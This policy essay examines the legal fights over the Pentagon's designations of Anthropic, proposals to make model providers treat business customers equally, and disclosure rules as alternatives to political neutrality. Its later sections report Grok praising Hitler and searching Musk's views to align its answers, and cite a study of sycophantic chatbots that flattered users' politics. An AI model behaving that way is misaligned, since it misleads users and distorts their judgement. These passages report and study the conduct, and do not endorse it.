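| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
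|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | The same, plus extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

### The California ruling

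Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused Section 3252.

Her finding on retaliation depended on motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. Even on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

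The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had silently refused the contract term. Lin rejected this, partly because the government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract's terms. In her view, that meant Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment by signing.

The evidence of a technical threat was weak. Anthropic's undisputed evidence showed that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

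Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, notes that her ruling lets the department switch to another provider by lawful means. The ruling also covered eight other agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that the 2018 Act doesn't require bad intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear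 that Claude would fail during an operation.

The Pentagon gained a more specific worry during the negotiations, after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on getting a supplier's approval by phone.

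The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch, but reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train. This is the majority's best answer to the evidence in California, though it doesn't explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a problem in a new version.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for that advocacy. Unlike the majority, Lin was also reviewing the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Her finding of retaliation is most convincing for those measures, because a dispute over one contract term can't easily explain anything that broad. Such a dispute can more plausibly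 explain a decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's discussions pointed to a different kind of threat.

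On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

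### Can a developer still refuse?

Neither court held that Anthropic had to drop its restrictions. A developer can still refuse a customer's terms, and the customer can buy from someone else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges that the government could simply have bought from another supplier.

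The appeals ruling makes refusal more expensive for a developer, because the Pentagon can also bar its contractors from using the developer's model in Pentagon work. The effect may spread beyond that work. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

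The majority's reasoning could also apply to any other developer that trains its model to refuse some requests, because doing so is, in the majority's sense, shaping how the product works and what it will decline to do. The Pentagon would still have to show a national security risk and explain why milder measures wouldn't work, but it wouldn't have to show that the company meant harm. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

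Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a mission-critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. His objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on clear terms before it relies on a model, and to leave if it can't get them. It is a much weaker reason to restrict what contractors use, unless their use of the model could make an operation fail.

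The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closer to a duty to serve. That law lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so it remains untested whether the law could also force a developer to remove restrictions or retrain a model. Forced retraining would raise the compelled-speech question again, since the government would be telling a developer what its model must be willing to write.

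The Pentagon's demand sounds like common carriage, except that the customer was in the stronger position. Innkeepers and railways had to serve all comers because a stranded traveller or a farmer beside a single railway line had no alternative. The Pentagon had several alternatives and far more power over its supplier than any traveller had over an innkeeper. A rule to protect people who depend on AI models would have to start with customers like the landlords' group, whose account a developer can close with little explanation.

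## Should model providers have to treat business customers alike?

Model providers probably should have to treat similar business customers alike, at least where those customers can't easily switch to another model. Companies that sell models through an API increasingly sell apps too, so they have a reason to give competing apps worse service. Anthropic and OpenAI have each moved to cut off a coding app after a rival bought it or was reported to be buying it. But both apps could turn to other models, which weakens the case for a broad rule.

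### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A coding app such as Cursor or Windsurf sends a programmer's request to a model and shows the code that comes back. The app's maker pays the model's provider. Anthropic sells Claude to such companies, but since February 2025 it has also sold its own coding app, Claude Code. OpenAI and Google also have coding apps, Codex and Gemini Code Assist. If Claude ran slowly in Cursor, some programmers would switch to Claude Code, so Anthropic could gain from serving its customer badly.

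It could also lose a lot of money. The website Amplifying says Cursor reportedly provided 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue at one point. A provider that depends this heavily on one customer has good reason to treat it well, but that reason weakens as the provider's own app grows.

Investments create a similar conflict. OpenAI's Startup Fund has invested in Harvey, which uses OpenAI's models in its software for lawyers. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that OpenAI therefore has an incentive to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups, though they don't claim it has done so.

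The providers' contracts also give them grounds to refuse competitors. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Read literally, this ban could cover any coding app that runs on Claude. The Google and OpenAI terms quoted in the paper forbid only the development of competing models.

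A few companies dominate the market. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that there are few large sellers because training a model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs little, so the biggest seller has the lowest average cost. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could, though on Menlo's figures it is still an oligopoly.

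### Windsurf

By April 2025 Windsurf had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, press reports said they had reached a deal. Less than a month later, before either company had announced anything, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf got "less than a week of notice", according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf removed direct access to those models for free users, looked for capacity from other companies that host Claude, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Some frustrated users left for competing apps.

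Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, then told a conference, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also mentioned limited computing resources, which Anthropic was expanding with Amazon's help, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

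OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other key staff. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Two days after Cognition announced its deal, Windsurf told paying users that they had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

Ramzanali and Rajan suspect that Anthropic also wanted to protect Claude Code. The timing suggests that OpenAI's involvement mattered more, because Windsurf still competed with Claude Code under its new owner. Anthropic may also have had more capacity by July, so the timing doesn't rule out a real shortage.

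### Cursor

In January 2026 Anthropic stopped its rival xAI from using Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer that counted xAI among its own customers. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude deepening rivalry in the AI race* reports that xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff they would be less productive, but that "it really forces us to develop our own coding products and models". Ramzanali and Rajan call the move an abuse of Anthropic's role as a gatekeeper.

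SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposing November 12 as the shutoff date, and that it would withhold its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It said it couldn't trust SpaceX because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before. Twitter had done so after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

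The loss was probably manageable for Cursor. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its AI traffic (Hart, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, 2026). Programmers could also keep using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly (IDC, *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026).

Anthropic treated Cursor the opposite way from Windsurf. The State of AI reports that within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. IDC suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to keep its access to SpaceX's computing resources. If so, Cursor kept Claude partly because its new owner had computing resources that Anthropic needed and that few start-ups can offer.

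Cursor also had about eleven weeks to prepare, while Windsurf had less than a week. European law would not have guaranteed either company more time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those cut off by one.

### The Vanderbilt proposal

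Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a statute for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University. Its main rule, modelled on the Communications Act of 1934, bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers" in price and service, including which versions of a model they can use. A provider would also have to treat outside customers as well as its own apps and the companies it invests in. The draft specifically forbids a provider to:

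- bundle a model with a product that the model doesn't need
- favour affiliated companies when computing power is scarce
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- use a customer's confidential business information to compete with its app.

Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on quality and refusals. The draft allows price tiers, but it may be hard to tell a fair tier from an unfair one. In May 2026, Anthropic again let subscribers use outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, but put that use on a separate credit meter (Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026)). Agents can use far more computing power than people do, which may justify a separate limit. A regulator would have to ask whether Anthropic's own tools faced the same limit when they used as much computing power.

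The draft does not require providers to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or on US sanctions and security lists. Its exception for crime and security is badly worded. Read literally, the statute would not "require" a provider to protect against fraud or illegal activity, but the drafters presumably meant that it would not prevent a provider from doing so. Congress could easily fix that. The draft also never defines "similarly situated", which is a bigger gap because most disputes would depend on what that phrase means.

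An equal-service rule would cover access, prices and speeds, not the viewpoints in a model's answers. If a developer refused the landlords' group API access for competitive reasons, the rule would probably require the developer to provide it, but the landlords couldn't use the rule to complain if the model then wrote better leaflets for the tenants. This makes the rule easier to defend under the First Amendment than a neutrality requirement, because a regulator can compare prices and speeds without judging anyone's politics.

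Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, and they are probably right. Windsurf and Cursor both used Claude to run coding apps, and the obvious difference between them was Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI, which hadn't happened. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI wasn't in a similar position to an independent one. But the draft's exceptions cover foreign adversaries, not business rivals, so Anthropic would probably have needed some evidence of harm beyond ordinary competition.

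### When computing power runs short

Anthropic's other reason, limited capacity, is harder to judge. Suppose a provider can handle 900 requests a second, and its own coding app and two rival apps each send 400. Equal treatment would give each app 300. If the provider gives its own app 400 and each rival 250, it breaks the draft's rule on scarce computing power.

The provider might prefer to drop one rival and serve the other two apps in full, which would take only 800 requests a second. The draft might allow this if the provider had a neutral reason, such as keeping the customer with the older contract. Dropping the rival that OpenAI was about to buy would be much harder to justify.

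Selling priority to whoever pays most doesn't fully prevent a provider from favoring its own app. The app can always afford the top tier, because the money stays within the company. A regulator might therefore need to check that the app could cover that price from its own revenue.

By spring 2026, Anthropic had been short of capacity for months, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. When it obtained more, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on several plans and substantially raised API limits for its Opus models. A regulator deciding whether that was even-handed would have to compare subscription limits with API limits, which work differently.

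### A customer that copies the model

A customer can use a model's answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. Distillation passes on some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights. IDC explains that Cursor could supply especially useful material for training Grok, because Cursor's users ask for so much code, debugging and review. A provider that had to keep serving a customer like this could be helping to build a model that replaces its own.

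Under the draft, a provider could probably refuse to serve a customer that copies its model, because that customer isn't in a similar position to one that doesn't, even though the exceptions don't mention copying. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes allegations that xAI had used Claude's answers to train coding models for months before Anthropic blocked it. If the allegations are true, Anthropic had a good reason to block xAI.

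OpenAI's decision on Cursor is a harder case, because nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. Its new owner's record gives OpenAI some reason for concern, but OpenAI also benefits from the decision, since Codex loses a leading competitor for programmers who want OpenAI's models. A regulator could ask whether a milder measure would work, such as independent audits of whether Cursor passes answers from OpenAI's models to the team that trains Grok, though OpenAI could reasonably doubt that audits would catch everything.

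If Congress added an exception for copying, it should cover customers that train competing models but not customers that sell competing apps. Anthropic's terms put both in the same clause. If a provider could refuse anyone with a "competing product", it could refuse the companies the rule is meant to protect.

### Broader and narrower rules

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose a much wider programme, covering the chips and cloud computing behind AI as well as models and apps. Besides equal treatment of customers, their tools include making products work together, public alternatives to private services, and structural separation, which stops a company from operating at two levels of the supply chain. They argue that rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust lawsuits after the harm. Windsurf's experience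 supports this, since no court could have decided an antitrust case in under a week.

Separation would remove the conflict of interest, because a provider with no coding app would gain nothing by slowing Cursor down. It would also take Claude Code and Codex away from the people who use them. Brookings argues that model companies bring skills to the app market that benefit customers, so it rejects a ban and prefers the Vanderbilt rule.

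*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) also supports a rule against discrimination. Ramzanali co-wrote the Vanderbilt proposal too, so the article is not independent support for it. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, to generative AI services.

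The narrowest version comes from Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*. ("Inference" means running a trained model to produce answers.) They would impose duties on a provider only if evidence showed that:

- many customers couldn't switch without costly rework or worse results
- the provider competed with those customers
- the provider could worsen their service without changing its prices.

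Cursor would have a weak case against OpenAI under this test if only 5% of its traffic used OpenAI's models. The Vanderbilt draft would apply to every model provider, however small. Limiting the rule to providers that customers depend on seems better, because a small company's refusal harms few people. But a regulator would have to identify those providers before a dispute began, or the finding would come too late to help a customer like Windsurf.

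### Does competition already protect customers?

Opponents can point out that the market leader keeps changing. OpenAI's share of the market fell from half at the end of 2023 to about a quarter two years later, according to Menlo. A provider that treats customers badly may lose them to the next leader. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for the few months it is ahead. A start-up could fail in that time. But Windsurf and Cursor both had other models to offer, and Brookings judged in March 2026 that the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could support a coding app equally well. The risk would be greater if one model became much better than the others, or if all three companies refused the same customer, which they might do because they all sell coding apps.

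Falling prices also suggest that providers are competing, but a low price doesn't help a customer the provider refuses to serve. Falling prices could even worsen the conflict of interest. Brookings cites an argument by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton that if models become interchangeable goods with thin profits, their makers will need revenue from apps to pay for data centres.

Open-weight models are a better protection, because a customer can download the published weights and run the model without needing anyone to keep supplying it. Amplifying reports that Cursor built its own Composer models on open models from the Chinese company Moonshot, partly to depend less on frontier developers. Narechania and Sitaraman consider open models only an imperfect substitute for other competition. Cursor's example partly supports their view, because Cursor relied on SpaceX's computing power to scale up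 Composer, and a small start-up might not find such a partner.

A more serious objection is that the rule could discourage investment. A company has less reason to spend billions on a better model if rivals can demand it on the day of release. The Supreme Court expressed a similar worry in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), when it ruled that Verizon's poor service to rival telephone companies did not violate antitrust law. Brookings thinks current antitrust law offers app makers little help.

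The Vanderbilt draft reduces this problem by leaving providers free to set their prices, as long as they don't discriminate. A provider could still respond by keeping its best model for its own apps. The draft might forbid that too, because it covers the provider's own apps and the availability of versions. In that case, a company that wanted to sell only a finished app might have to sell the model behind it. But app makers may invest more if their supplier can't suddenly cut them off. Ramzanali and Rajan expect the rule to increase innovation overall, but they don't estimate the size of either effect.

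### Slower service

A provider could also make a rival's service slightly worse instead of openly refusing to serve it. Besanson and Celani cite economic research suggesting that it can be more profitable to keep rivals "living but not thriving" than to shut them out. Customers would struggle to prove that a provider had deliberately worsened their service, since heavy demand or a safety check could also slow an answer.

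Besanson and Celani propose an audit that compares the provider's own app with outside customers in the same region, at the same load and on the same service tier. The auditor would look at error rates, refused requests and the slowest responses. A gap of more than about 15% that lasted seven days would be a warning sign, unless the provider had documented an objective reason for it. For example, if 95% of requests from the provider's own app finish within 4 seconds and 95% of a rival's finish within 5, the gap is 25%, and the auditor would investigate if it lasted seven days. The provider could keep the rival's figure at 4.5 seconds indefinitely without triggering an investigation, because that gap is only 12.5%.

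A provider's own app may be faster without any favouritism, because it runs in the same data centre as the model, and an auditor would have to allow for that. Comparing speeds also wouldn't show whether outside customers get worse answers. To check that, the auditor could send the same coding tasks through the provider's app and through the API and compare the results, though differences between the apps would complicate the comparison.

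Besanson and Celani don't report testing their audit on a real provider. Customers couldn't run it alone, because they can't see how quickly the model responds to the provider's own app. A rule against unjustified refusals would be easier to enforce. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf and OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, both customers knew what they were losing and when, and both providers gave reasons that a regulator could have examined.

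## What could be required instead of neutrality?

A government that can't require neutral answers could still require developers to show how they shape a model's politics. It could make them publish the rules they train a model to follow, publish their system prompts, or submit to independent tests with public results. It could also require them to let users choose a model's outlook within limits. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose facts than a neutrality requirement. But disclosure doesn't remove a slant, and it works best against deliberate steering, which usually leaves written instructions.

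### What developers already promise

Developers have published political rules for their models although no law required it. OpenAI's are the most detailed. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids models to steer users towards the models' own agenda, including by leaving out certain viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial topic. When a question has several sides, the model should give the strongest arguments for each, with space in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two measures can conflict, since many people may accept a claim with little evidence behind it, and OpenAI doesn't specify which matters more.

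Users can still ask for advocacy. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should agree to argue that cities ought to limit buildings to three storeys. OpenAI used to be warier of persuasion. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the earlier defaults. In the 2025 version of the spec, the model argues back when a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind."

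OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026, reorganising it around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, it asks Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer political opinions, "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do" (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). Anthropic also puts some of this into Claude's system prompt, which, according to Fortune (2025), tells Claude to use neutral terms and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing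 Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description.

Google has published guidelines for its Gemini app. xAI has mostly explained its approach through Grok's system prompts, which it began publishing in May 2025.

| Developer | When the model may give an opinion | When it presents several sides | What it treats as settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (October 2025) | When a user or business customer asks it to adopt a viewpoint | On moral and political questions with significant disagreement | Positions with the strongest scientific support, and the wrongness of slavery and genocide |
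| Anthropic | Rarely without being asked, and it may decline even then | Where there is no empirical or moral consensus | Matters on which such a consensus exists |
| Google | When the user asks for a particular view | On contested political, moral and religious topics | Established scientific and medical consensus, at least where errors could cause harm |
| xAI (July 2025) | When it can substantiate a claim well, even a "politically incorrect" one | On controversial questions, using sources from all parties | Whatever it finds well substantiated, on the assumption that opinions in the media are biased |

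The biggest difference is in the last column. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly defer to expert consensus, while xAI told Grok to start from distrust of the media. A reader who knows this can predict fairly well where the models will disagree.

### Publishing the rules

A published rule helps people tell a policy from a mistake, which is one of the reasons Anthropic gives for publishing its constitution. Executive Order 14319, for example, criticizes an unnamed model for refusing to approve of misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec contains almost the same question and gives "Yes" as the right answer. An OpenAI model that answered "No" would break the company's own rule, so a critic could ask OpenAI to fix the model without having to prove a hidden agenda.

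The published rules don't show how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In February 2025 it reported that they followed the Spec much better than they had the previous May, but with "significant room for growth". The public version may also omit details, so a developer could publish a fair-sounding principle and leave the politically important choices to its private guidance for raters. A publication duty would have to cover that guidance too.

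Developers can also withdraw voluntary promises. In January 2025 OpenAI removed a statement that models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy document on the American AI industry. A spokesperson said the change was meant to "streamline" the text, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). The Model Spec also changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on August 18, and the larger revision came about ten weeks later. A law could require developers to keep every dated version public so that people can compare them.

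The hardest problem is how to punish a developer that breaks its own rules. If every bad answer could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would replace OpenAI's worked examples with a few sentences about fairness. A legislature could avoid this by penalising companies for hiding or misstating the rules they use, but not for a model's occasional failure to follow them.

### Publishing system prompts

System prompts are closer to what a model does on a given day. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest mandatory disclosure of commercial models' system prompts as a lawful alternative to the FTC's draft policy, since companies use these prompts to write down how they want to steer their models. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some level of transparency about system prompts. Federal agencies can already ask for their vendors'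 system prompts.

An incident with Grok shows how disclosing a model's instructions can help. In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X, and its displayed reasoning revealed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users caught this quickly because xAI had not hidden Grok's instructions. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

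In May, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, people noticed within hours, but outsiders had no official copy of the prompt to check. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change. A published prompt would have shown the cause only if it was up to date, and an employee who could avoid a review could probably have avoided a manual publication step as well. A useful rule would therefore require developers to automatically publish whatever prompt the live system is using.

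xAI responded by posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In early July, anyone could read a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X. xAI deleted the line, but its later explanation blamed outdated code that had fed other instructions to the bot for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Publication gave the public an obvious suspect, though possibly the wrong one, and it didn't prevent the episode.

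That same month, users testing Grok 4 found that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Reading its prompt would not have revealed this behavior, because the prompt contained no instruction to do it. xAI said the model had identified itself as xAI's product and searched for the company's or Musk's views to align itself with them.

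Publishing prompts exposes an instruction like "favour tenants" but reveals little about what a model learned in training. A prompt may also contain lines that help a developer detect attacks, and publishing those would help attackers. A law could let companies withhold such lines, with a regulator checking that they contain no political instructions.

### The law of forced disclosure

A disclosure requirement compels speech, so a company can challenge it under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result depends largely on which test the court applies. Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what someone must say. If the speech is commercial, they can use a less demanding test from the *Central Hudson* case, under which the rule must directly advance a substantial government interest and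 go no further than necessary.

The easiest test for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission, reasoning that a business has only a minimal interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells. Under this test, a government may require a "purely factual and uncontroversial" statement if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial government interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws when they apply this test.

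In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court made that test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Court ruled against California and refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies now argue that even an accurate statement falls outside *Zauderer* if its subject is controversial. This argument has also succeeded outside politics, with courts striking down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risks.

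For AI, the most useful precedent is a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court blocked a state law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. By that reasoning, a duty to publish a system prompt has a good chance of being upheld, because the company has already written the prompt and doesn't have to adopt the state's vocabulary. Public Knowledge and its co-authors make a similar point. A duty to label a model "left-leaning" would probably fail, because the company would have to accept a disputed judgement about itself.

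xAI's challenge to a California law, AB 2013, is an early test. The law requires developers to post a general summary of their training data, covering matters such as its sources, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it on March 4. He thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech, because they help the public compare models. He was inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial, but doubted that *Zauderer* reached this far beyond misleading advertisements, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI's appeal was still pending in June 2026.

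xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data. Bernal's ruling rejected this because the remark xAI relied on came from a supporter's testimony, not from a legislator or the statute. The same argument would be much stronger against a law on political slant, because its sponsors would almost certainly say that slant was their target. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts that help customers evaluate a product, and to avoid making companies assess their own bias.

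Even if California wins, the summaries will reveal little about politics, because readers can't predict a finished model's political leaning from a list of sources.

### Independent tests

Testing shows how a model actually answers, which a published document can't do. Developers already test their own models, but they choose the questions and the conditions. An independent tester could use ordinary accounts, keep the questions secret until the test was over, and publish the answers along with the scores.

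The tester still needs a standard, which could be the developer's own rules. Suppose a company promises that its model will argue either side of a policy question, and a tester sends it 200 requests for leaflets supporting the rent cap and 200 for leaflets opposing it. If the model writes 196 supporting leaflets and 150 opposing ones, the company has broken its promise, whatever the right definition of neutrality is. Public Knowledge and its co-authors similarly suggest using test results to check claims that companies already make in their advertising. They don't think benchmarks are reliable enough to become a required disclosure, because reviews have found that many don't measure what they are supposed to measure.

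A company could pass this standard by promising very little. If its published rules favoured tenants, a model that wrote worse leaflets for landlords would pass. A tester could therefore add an outside standard, such as maximum equal approval from both sides, which Stray (2025) set out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. The results would be useful even if no developer agreed with that standard, as long as the tester published the method.

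*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), reaches a related conclusion about discrimination. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to define a fair outcome in advance, so the paper proposes specifying what companies must investigate and disclose instead. It would also give duties to businesses that build products on someone else's model, since they are closer to the users. Those duties matter a great deal for political slant, because a test of ChatGPT can't show what a campaign's chatbot tells voters after the campaign has added its own prompt.

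Raman and colleagues acknowledge that gathering information doesn't guarantee accountability. Some companies have changed or suspended products after embarrassing audits, but an audit puts less pressure on a company if its customers don't care about the result. A company might even advertise a finding that its model leaned right.

The form of the duty also affects its chances in court. If a law makes a developer publish a bias score, the developer can argue that the score expresses a controversial judgement. A law that only stops developers from closing researchers' accounts for testing their products should be easier to defend, because the researchers do the speaking, but it depends on someone other than the developer paying for the tests.

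### Letting users choose

Another approach is to let each user choose the kind of answer they get. A voter who asked about the rent cap could choose a balanced answer, the tenants' case, the landlords' case or a direct recommendation. Neither the government nor the developer would then impose one political outlook on everybody. Users can already do much of this by asking, and OpenAI treats its objective point of view as a default that users may override. A legal duty would require every large developer to offer the choice as a visible setting.

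The setting could change which values an answer emphasises, but the evidence on whether rent caps reduce building, for example, should stay the same for everyone. Someone would still have to decide which facts were settled, and people would still dispute those decisions. The dispute would matter less, though, because users who wanted one-sided arguments about values could have them.

The main worry is that people would choose a model that flatters their views, and the evidence for this is mixed. In ratings that Stray and colleagues collected, Americans only slightly preferred answers that agreed with them over balanced answers. But participants were rating single answers, not choosing a chatbot to keep using.

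*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Rathje and colleagues, is more discouraging. In experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with their political views to those that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants also considered these chatbots unbiased and those that challenged them highly biased. The experiments mainly compared agreement with disagreement, so they are weaker evidence about whether people would turn down a balanced answer. But they suggest that people who choose a model that agrees with them may soon forget that they chose it for that reason.

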